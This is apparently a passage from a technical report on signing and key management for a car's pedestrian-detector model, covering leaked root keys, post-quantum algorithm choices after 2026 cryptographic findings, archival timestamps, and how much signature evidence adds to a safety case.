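The factory sets each chip's fuses, so cars built in 2033 can have a different root key from cars built in 2028. But the start-up program in the chip's permanent memory can only use the algorithms its designers chose in 2027. A designer choosing in 2000 would probably have picked 1,024-bit RSA with SHA-1, and NIST disallowed both for new signatures after 2013. Aircraft makers have a harder problem, since they may build one type for 30 years and airlines may fly the last one for another 30.

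### Root keys that leaked

The traditional arrangement is a company root key in an offline HSM. The root key signs certificates for the keys that the carmaker uses for everyday releases, and the carmaker can replace those keys. This requires no outside service, and the car can check everything without an internet connection. But the carmaker has to keep the root key secret and usable for 27 years, and other companies have failed to keep theirs secret.

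In 2022, a programmer wanted to run home-made software on the infotainment system of a 2021 Hyundai Ioniq. The programmer searched the web for the public key that the system used to check updates and found it in a programming tutorial, along with the matching private key. The programmer used the private key to sign an update, which the car accepted, and installed it from a USB stick. The update affected the infotainment system, not the brakes. This could not have happened if Hyundai's supplier had generated its own key inside a hardware security module (HSM).

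In spring 2023, extortionists published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. In those files, the firmware security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs against a key fixed in the hardware, much like the fuses in the camera chip, so MSI could not replace the Boot Guard keys in computers it had already sold.

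Binarly's PKfail report of July 2024 described a failure that had gone on for much longer, affecting firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. Nearly 900 device models trusted test keys that came from the firmware supplier AMI and had warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. Device makers should have replaced these keys with their own. The private half of one had turned up in a public code repository. The carmaker could guard against this by having its release system reject any image that trusts a known test key.

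*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) gives a more recent example, a private key failure at the certificate authority eMudhra. Anyone with an authority's intermediate key can issue certificates for any website. None of these cases required breaking the signature algorithm.

### Keyless signing when the services are gone

Keyless signing leaves no long-lived private key to steal, because each certificate lasts about ten minutes. But checking a 2028 signature in 2040 then depends on records kept by other organisations.

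Suppose the transparency log shuts down in 2035. The investigator in 2041 can still check the signature offline with trustworthy saved copies of the certificate authority's root certificate and the log's public key, because the bundle contains the certificate and the proof of inclusion. But without a copy of the log, nobody can look for unexpected signatures in the carmaker's name. The carmaker also can't make new signatures through the closed service, so if its cars accept only those signatures, they can't install the 2049 fix.

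If the login provider closes, old signatures still pass. The certificate records the provider and the account as text, and the checking program only compares that text with the policy. But the investigator can no longer ask the provider who controlled the account in 2028, so the carmaker should keep its own record.

An expired email domain is more dangerous because a stranger can buy it, as with an expired domain in a list of images. Suppose the university laboratory signed its base model as `release@lab.example`, then closed and let the domain lapse. The domain's new owner could recreate the address, log in and get a genuine Sigstore certificate for the old identity. A doctored "update" to the base model would then pass the carmaker's check. The carmaker can defend itself by accepting this identity only for signatures dated before the laboratory closed, but somebody has to notice the closure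 and change the policy.

Mergers cause a similar problem. If another company buys the carmaker and gives its staff new addresses, the holders of the old identity should use it to sign a statement naming its successor while they still control it. Otherwise customers have no good way to tell the real successor from an impostor.

The company root key is better for software in the car because the carmaker or its successor can control everything needed for the 2049 fix. Keyless signing is better for training records because many people and machines sign them, and the investigator can install a newer checking program, which isn't possible in the chip's permanent memory.

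### Splitting, replacing and revoking a root key

Under threshold signing, several people must cooperate to produce a valid signature. One way is to give five people separate keys and have the car require signatures from any three, as Uptane allows. Another is to split one key mathematically. This toy version needs two of three shares:

```
line:      y = 7 + 5x     (the secret is 7, the value at x = 0)
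shares:    x = 1: 12      x = 2: 17      x = 3: 22
```

Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret. Real schemes use very large numbers and remainders. The holders can sign without assembling the key in one place, and the result looks like an ordinary signature, so even a chip that accepts only one key can check it.

If signing requires three of the five shares, the carmaker can lose two and still sign, and a thief needs three. If each share had a 10% chance of being lost by 2054, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.9%. The losses would not be independent if all five shares were kept in the same building or in the same faulty model of HSM.

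Rotation means replacing a key while the old one still works. In Uptane, enough holders of both the old and the new root keys must sign each new list of keys. A car that has been offline for eight years can then check each list in order, provided the carmaker has kept them all.

Rotating keys in software cannot change the key in the chip's fuses. The affected MSI computers had no spare root key, but the carmaker could reserve fuses for, say, four root keys and let a signed command disable any of them. It would keep three of the private keys unused in separate places.

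A new key doesn't protect the car until the car stops accepting the old one. Valsorda makes the same point about authentication in general, which isn't secure while any vulnerable key is still trusted. But if the carmaker disables a leaked key too soon, a car whose software carries only that key's signature won't start. The carmaker should re-sign the same software with the new key, send the new signature to the car and confirm that the car accepts it before disabling the old key.

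### Checking a 2028 signature in 2041

Re-signing a training record in 2036 shows that somebody vouched for it in 2036. The investigator wants to know what the carmaker said in 2028, before the accident. Archival timestamps can preserve that evidence:

1. In 2028, the carmaker signs the record. An independent timestamp authority then signs a statement containing the time and a digest that covers both the record and the signature.
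2. In 2033, before the authority's algorithm or certificate becomes unreliable, the archive obtains another timestamp. This one covers the record, the original signature and the 2028 timestamp.
3. The archive repeats this whenever necessary, using newer algorithms.

In 2041, the investigator checks the newest timestamp and works back to the original 2028 signature. By then anyone might be able to forge that signature, but the timestamps show that it existed before forgery was feasible.

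If the hash function starts to weaken, the archive has to hash the original files again with a stronger one. Timestamping only the old digest would not be enough, because an attacker might later find a different file that matches it. The carmaker therefore has to keep the files as well as their digests.

The announcements of December 2026 make the cut-off date hard to choose. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found have always existed, and they are not publishing exactly when they found them, so an outsider can't tell when someone could first have forged a signature on an affected algorithm. A carmaker with old signatures on 256-bit elliptic curves should get post-quantum timestamps for them now, because the signatures will become harder to defend each year.

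### What the 2026 results mean for signatures in use

The attack on HAWK has no direct effect on vehicles. HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and reports that it affects no production systems. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

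*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which is a reason not to put a young signature scheme in permanent memory.

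Researchers also factored two RSA challenge numbers in 2026, RSA-260 (862 bits) and RSA-896 (896 bits). The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the second result, achieved with Claude, came 16 days after the first. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best publicly known factoring method, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Any vehicle that still relies on 1,024-bit RSA urgently needs replacement keys. The records provide little evidence about the security of 2,048-bit keys unless someone finds a better method.

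In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms that they did not name. These weaknesses could be much more serious for deployed signatures. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

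Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys on P-256, the most common 256-bit curve. Chrome will still trust 2,048-bit RSA certificate authority keys, and Garrett infers that P-256 is probably now the weaker of the two. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what an attack would cost. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) explains that the rule does not cover private certificate authorities, so it would not disrupt a carmaker's own signing system.

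Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advises people to assume the warning covers RSA as well as elliptic curves. He says Cloudflare received a briefing, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Prince may have had quantum computers partly in mind. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance does not say anyone has broken any of these algorithms.

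| In the vehicle | Public evidence on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AES-128 keys, as in SHE | No reported effect on the full cipher; the July attack covers 7 of its 10 rounds |
| SHA-256 digests | No reported effect |
| RSA-1024 | Obsolete, and within reach of well-funded attackers |
| RSA-2048 | No published break; the NSA accepts it in some older systems |
| RSA-3072 and P-384 | No published break; the NSA accepts both as a stopgap for root keys |
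| P-256 and Ed25519 | No published break, but the NSA wants operators to find them, and Valsorda thinks they are broken or much weaker |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | The two companies say their findings don't affect them |

No published work shows that the weaknesses affect AES-128, SHA-256, RSA-2048, RSA-3072 or P-384. The companies that found the weaknesses have given an explicit assurance only for the NIST post-quantum standards.

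The risk also depends on whose key it is. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a computer's security chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk. This could apply to the key one camera computer uses to sign its reports, because breaking it exposes only one car, but not to the carmaker's release key, because one forged release could go to the whole fleet.

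Cars already on the road may have P-256 signature checks in permanent memory. The carmaker can send an update that makes the cars' update software require a post-quantum signature as well, and should do so while it still trusts P-256. A forged P-256 signature alone would then not be enough to get a malicious update accepted over the air. An attacker who could already write to the car's storage might still forge the start-up signature, and removing that risk could require replacing the chip.

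### Choosing algorithms for the 2027 chip

NIST published two post-quantum signature standards for general use in August 2024: FIPS 204, which defines ML-DSA, and FIPS 205, which defines SLH-DSA. An earlier document, SP 800-208, approves two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for uses such as firmware signing. Typical sizes are as follows:

| Scheme | What its security depends on | Public key | Signature |
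|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | A hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| LMS, tree of height 10 | A hash function | 56 bytes | About 1,450 bytes |

Even the largest of these signatures is tiny compared with a 25 MB detector, and the fuses only need to store a digest of the public key.

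In the simplest hash-based signature scheme, the signer prepares two secret random numbers for each bit of a message's digest and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1, and anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. Each set of numbers should sign only one message, because a forger could combine the numbers revealed by two signatures to sign other messages. LMS uses a more compact version of this scheme and puts many one-time public keys in a Merkle tree, whose root is the long-term public key.

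A tree of height 10 allows 1,024 signatures. That is more than enough for the camera's start-up software, which needs 324 signatures for one release a month over 27 years. It is far too few for Uptane's Director, which signs new instructions for every request and would need ML-DSA or something similar.

The HSM must never use the same part of an LMS key twice. Restoring an old backup could cause reuse, so SP 800-208 forbids exporting the private key from the hardware. But if the only HSM fails in 2035, the carmaker can't sign the 2049 fix. The carmaker should therefore create separate trees in several HSMs in 2027 and have the chip accept all of them. SLH-DSA avoids this problem because the signer doesn't have to track which parts of the key it has used, but its signatures are longer and take more computation to produce. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft with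 additional versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make a limited number of signatures.

ML-DSA is easier to use for everyday signing, but its long-term security is slightly more doubtful. Shortly before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published research showing a theoretical weakness in the kind of mathematics ML-DSA uses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the weakness does not lead to a practical break but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" about long-term security. NIST still has confidence in its standards but considers it urgent to re-evaluate projections as AI tools improve.

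That confidence is good enough for software the carmaker can update. LMS or SLH-DSA looks safer for the key in the fuses, because the chip already relies on a hash function to check the software. The NSA (2026) likewise wants buyers to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be impossible to change later. It also wants them to leave enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

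US deadlines point the same way, although they don't bind a company selling cars to the public:

- From 1 January 2027, Otto reports, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.
- By 31 December 2031, the most important other federal systems must use post-quantum signatures, a year after the deadline for key establishment. Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* gives these dates from an executive order of June 2026.
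- The US military's systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or face withdrawal, and must use it by the end of 2031, according to Skadden (2026), a law firm that expects the federal rules to spread through suppliers.
- After 2035, NIST would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures altogether, under a draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. RSA-2048 would already be deprecated after 2030.

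News reports differ on when the June order requires agencies to finish. Otto gives 2030, while Matishak and Martin give 2035 and say the earlier dates apply only to important systems. Even if the deadline is 2035, a chip that can check only RSA-3072 signatures would have up to 19 years of service left after NIST disallowed them.

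## How much a signature is worth in a safety argument

A carmaker that can still check its signatures in 2054 also has to explain what they add to the argument that the car is safe. Safety engineers have standard ways to write such arguments, which make it easier to see which steps a signature supports.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The paper also says engineers should maintain a case from the start of development until the product goes out of service. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A similar notation, claims-arguments-evidence, uses different names and shapes.

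In GSN, an engineer can mark a link in the tree with an assurance claim point, which leads to a separate argument for trusting that link. A link from "the signature check passed" to "nobody has altered the file" might lead to an argument about who holds the key. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) put such conditions in a "side-claim" next to the step that depends on them.

They also want engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for a claim without showing that the claim is false, as when someone copies the carmaker's signing key. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a car whose detector has the wrong digest.

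### The argument for PD-5.1

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim name the exact system and model versions and the conditions of use. For PD-5.1, the part of the safety case about the detector might read:

```
Top claim   With engine e60b..., the detector finds pedestrians in time for
            the car to brake (city streets, day and rain, up to 50 km/h)

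Claim 1     The tested model met its requirements
Claim 2     The model in the car is the tested model, or a verified
            conversion of it
Claim 3     The dataset the engineers analysed is the dataset they used
Claim 4     The data were adequate for these streets and conditions

Side-claim  These four claims are enough to establish the top claim
```

| Claim | What cryptographic evidence contributes | What else the claim needs |
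|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests passed | A digest in the test report ties the results to one file | The tests, and a sound way to judge the results |
| 2. Same model | The car's file has the tested digest, or a signed record or re-derivation links the two files | Evidence that a conversion did no harm |
| 3. Same dataset | The roots in the review and the training record match | An honest and complete training record |
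| 4. Adequate data | Nothing directly | Analysis of the images and labels |

Claim 2 has a precedent in ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby break the claim that a test process is sound into three parts: the method of judging results is sound, the procedure is sound, and "the tested software is the actual software". If the requirements have changed since the previous version of a system, and nothing more is known about the method of judging results, they give no weight to evidence that the method worked well on that version. The carmaker should be just as strict about PD-5.0 test results offered in support of PD-5.1.

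*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Here the measured claim is that a checking program accepted a signature on `pd51.engine`. The useful claim is that the car runs the engine the engineers tested. To get from the first to the second, the carmaker has to argue that the key was under control, that the program works, and that the signed digest is the one in the test report. A safety case that goes straight from "signature valid" to "correct model installed" leaves out these three steps.

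Supporting claim 4 takes a different kind of work. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins judges data by their relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, the same criteria as in AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain. The engineers remove images of signs that British roads don't have, check a random sample of the labels, and add synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain.

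Hawkins's engineers also start from weights trained for a self-driving truck, on the grounds that the two vehicles' driving scenarios are similar. The account of the data and the reused weights mentions no digests or signatures. An assessor could accept the justification and still ask how the engineers know that they loaded the truck's weights, which they could show with a one-line digest.

### A thousand to one, or one to one

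To measure what a piece of evidence E adds to a claim C, an assessor can compare how likely E is if C is true with how likely it is if C is false:

```
odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)
```

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is one of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence, and Turing and Good used it for codebreaking in the Second World War. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

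All the figures in the next two examples are invented. Suppose that 1 in every 100 engine files arrives altered, that every unaltered file passes the signature check, and that 1 in every 1,000 altered files passes. An unaltered file is then 1,000 times as likely to pass as an altered one, so a valid signature raises the odds that a file is unaltered from 99:1 to 99,000:1. Out of 100,000 files, the check would accept 99,000 unaltered files and one altered file.

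The chance of one in 1,000 comes almost entirely from people and procedures, because SHA-256 itself is so hard to defeat. Suppose that faulty disks and connections damaged 900 of those 1,000 altered files, people without the signing key changed 99, and someone with the key changed the last one. Several checks would then compare as follows:

| Check | Altered files that pass, out of 1,000 | Ratio in favour of "unaltered" |
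|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRC, which a competent attacker can satisfy | About 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Signature | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Two signatures made with the same key | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Signature, plus comparison with a digest the assessor holds | 0.05 on average | 20,000 to 1 |

The last figure assumes that 1 in 20 of the people who misuse the key could also change the assessor's copy. Tighter control of the key could improve most of these numbers, but a longer hash would not improve any of them.

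According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), the ratios for two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Two signatures from the same key don't meet this condition, because whoever can forge one can forge the other, so their ratios of 1,000 can't be multiplied to give a million to one. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds that even diverse evidence need not be independent. The assessor's digest is useful because an attacker would have to defeat a different person to change it.

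The same signature is not evidence for or against poisoning if developers sign poisoned and clean models equally often. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 available base models are poisoned, and that developers sign 70% of both kinds, a ratio of 1 to 1. The carmaker would find 700 signed models, 14 of them poisoned, which is the same 2% as among all 1,000.

A careless safety case could make this look better by stating that the base model has a valid signature and that the engineers are 98% confident it is clean. Both statements would be true, but the engineers were already 98% confident before they checked the signature. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this and recommend looking at how much the evidence changed the estimate.

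In practice the ratio might be slightly above 1, if careful developers are more likely to sign. But attackers can sign too, and they have more reason to once customers treat a signature as evidence of quality.

### A published case that relies on a signature

A signature can support a claim about quality if the signer signs only after a good inspection. *Quantitative Toolchain Assurance* (Volpano, Malzahn and colleagues, 2023), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, builds a small assurance case on this idea. The case's top claim is that a program signed with Alice's private key has no undefined behaviours (errors such as reading past the end of an array).

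The claim depends on several others. Alice must sign only when two analysis tools have found nothing wrong, and a clean result from the tools must mean that the program is clean. The key pair must belong to Alice, nobody else may know the private key, and factoring large numbers must be hard. Volpano and colleagues treat the difficulty of factoring as beyond the engineers' control. They estimate the others from experience and combine the estimates into one number, the strength of the case.

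The estimate for the analysis tools starts with 19 successes and 43 failures, an average of 31%. Since the strength is a product, it could not exceed 31% even if everything about Alice and the key were certain.

That 31% is the share of faulty programs that the tools catch, not the chance that a program they pass is clean. If the tools never raise false alarms, as the paper assumes, every clean program passes and so do 69% of the faulty ones. A clean program is therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a faulty one to get Alice's signature. If her tools caught 95% of faulty programs, it would be 20 times as likely. The inspection provides the evidence that a program is clean, and the signature links that inspection to the file. The same would be true if the carmaker's head of quality assurance signed datasets only after a label review.

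Volpano and colleagues also note that the number rises if engineers leave the secrecy of the key out of the calculation and list it as another threat they can't control. An assessor should therefore read the list of exclusions before the number.

### How other safety arguments treat provenance

Few published safety cases give a signature a central role. In Assurance 2.0, provenance normally accompanies other evidence. A test result, for example, comes with a description of its origin and the methods and tools that produced it. Assessors review this material without repeating the developers' work, though they may commission independent analyses. There seems to be no public account of an assessor accepting or rejecting a model signature in the safety case of a car or aircraft.

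Security engineers write assurance cases too. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes cases that have the same structure of claims and evidence and are also drawn in GSN. In a joint safety and security case, the carmaker could attach the security team's argument about keys and updates to claim 2. The safety team would then know which of its conclusions depend on that argument.

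*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a rule that would stop engineers from treating a signature as proof of more than it can establish. Each source of evidence has a list of properties it can establish, and the system rejects evidence from that source for any other property. A signed build record could establish which program produced `pd51.engine`. If someone added a field to the record saying that the detector met its safety requirements, the system would reject it. Koch presents this as a design with reference code, without evidence from production use, but the carmaker could apply the same rule with a one-page table.

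*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) describes a tool that can find gaps in a long argument by checking whether each claim has evidence and whether the provenance is complete. But a complete record can still omit what the assessor needs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a bill of materials lists an artifact's contents but doesn't record whether a person reviewed a change.

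### Five ways to undercut the signature

For claim 2, a careful assessor would raise at least these doubts:

| What the evidence rests on | Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's honesty | The signer swapped the engine before signing | A digest printed by the test bench and held by the assessor |
| The key | Someone else has a copy | Protected hardware, and a match between signatures made and releases approved |
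| The checking program | It accepts altered files | A deliberately damaged engine that it rejects |
| The scope of the manifest | The car also reads a settings file that the manifest omits | A comparison of the manifest with the files the camera program opens |
| The date | Someone made the signature after the key leaked and backdated it | A timestamp from an independent authority |

One way to report progress is a Baconian probability, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. If the carmaker had resolved four of the five, it would write 4|5. This count is useful for tracking work but is a poor measure of confidence, because a stolen key counts the same as a missing timestamp on a file that nobody disputes.

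*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways engineers can handle a defeater under Assurance 2.0: refute it, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or perhaps accept it as a residual doubt. The people applying the method decide how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt only if its risk is small, and they want engineers to count small doubts that could add up, since 10 might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

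### Putting the four claims together

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply confidences when claims build on one another, with each figure assuming that the earlier claims are true. With invented figures for PD-5.1:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers and access rights only | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
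| With signatures and matching roots | 95% | 99.9% | 99% | 85% | 80% |
| With perfect integrity evidence | 95% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| With signatures, and better data analysis | 95% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 89% |

On these figures, adding the first signatures and digests raises overall confidence by 15 percentage points. After that, perfecting them would add one point, while better analysis of the data would add nine. A carmaker with no digests in its test reports should add them first, and one that already has them should probably spend its next month analyzing its data on wheelchair users.

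The percentages are good for comparing options but not for setting a pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway that found implausible results from all twelve methods it examined, and they no longer recommend two of their own simpler methods for general use. Even the new method can give odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by 90% confidence in that independence and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although a second analysis shouldn't make the test results less convincing.

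### When a key leaks or a dataset is withdrawn

A leaked key should be treated like a successful defeater in Assurance 2.0, which usually makes a claim "unsupported" rather than false. Every claim that depends on that claim becomes unsupported too.

Suppose the carmaker discovers in May 2030 that someone copied its release key in January. Engines with independent timestamps from before January keep their support. For later ones, neither claim 2 nor the top claim is supported, even if nobody has tampered with any car. If the thief could get half of all altered files past the check, a valid signature would favour "unaltered" by only 2:1. The starting odds that a file is unaltered should also fall, because people who steal signing keys often mean to use them. If those odds drop from 99:1 to 9:1, the signature raises them only to 18:1, a probability of about 95%.

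The carmaker can restore claim 2 for existing engines without repeating a road test. It hashes the engines in the cars and compares the digests with those in the assessor's copies of the test reports. The cars have to measure and report the digests through software that doesn't depend on the stolen key, since doctored software could report a false digest. The carmaker must also replace the key before it can rely on new signatures.

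A withdrawn dataset affects different claims. Suppose the university laboratory withdraws the images behind PD-5.1's base model after finding poisoned ones among them. All the signatures are still valid, and claims 2 and 3 are unaffected. Claim 4 now has a rebutting defeater, and claim 1 needs another look because the tests may not have included the trigger. The carmaker can use the provenance record to identify which detectors to investigate. If the laboratory had withdrawn the images over a licence dispute, there would be no new evidence against the data, but nobody could obtain them to re-examine claim 4. The carmaker therefore needs to know why the laboratory withdrew them.

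Neither event changes a byte in the car, so someone who reopens the safety case only when the software changes would miss both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a safety case list the changes and observations that call for revalidation. Koch would bind each piece of evidence to an exact digest and a list of its dependencies, and would recheck more widely when that list is incomplete. For PD-5.1, the list should name the release key, the base model, each dataset and the checking program, and the person responsible for watching each one.

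### Four ways to write the argument

Supporters of configuration management would base claims 2 and 3 on the approved baseline. They would cite the configuration index, the change records and an audit as evidence, using digests to make the audit exact. They would treat a signature as one of several controls, and would accept a strong archive without a signature.

People who want models signed like software would attach a signature to claim 2 and treat an unsigned engine as unsupported. They would also sign the test report and the label review, so an assessor could see who vouched for each. This is sensible as long as nobody counts a signature as a second review.

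People who want proof of how a model was made would put most of their effort into claim 3. They could use the chain of signed records from Spoczynski and colleagues, or ask an independent laboratory to repeat the training.

The sceptics would start with claim 4, and might treat claims 2 and 3 as side-claims under the test results. But they would still need claim 2, because even the most thorough study of the data is irrelevant if the car runs a different model.

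All four could endorse the same tree of claims, but they would still disagree about whether a missing signature should stop a release, whether a supplier's own training record is enough for claim 3, and how much of the budget should go to claim 4. The likelihood ratios depend on how often altered files get through, and the carmaker can measure part of that by sending altered engines through its own release process. As with spot checks on a converted file, 3,000 rejections in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such files would pass. That result would apply only to the kinds of alteration the testers tried, and would not measure the risk from an insider with the key.
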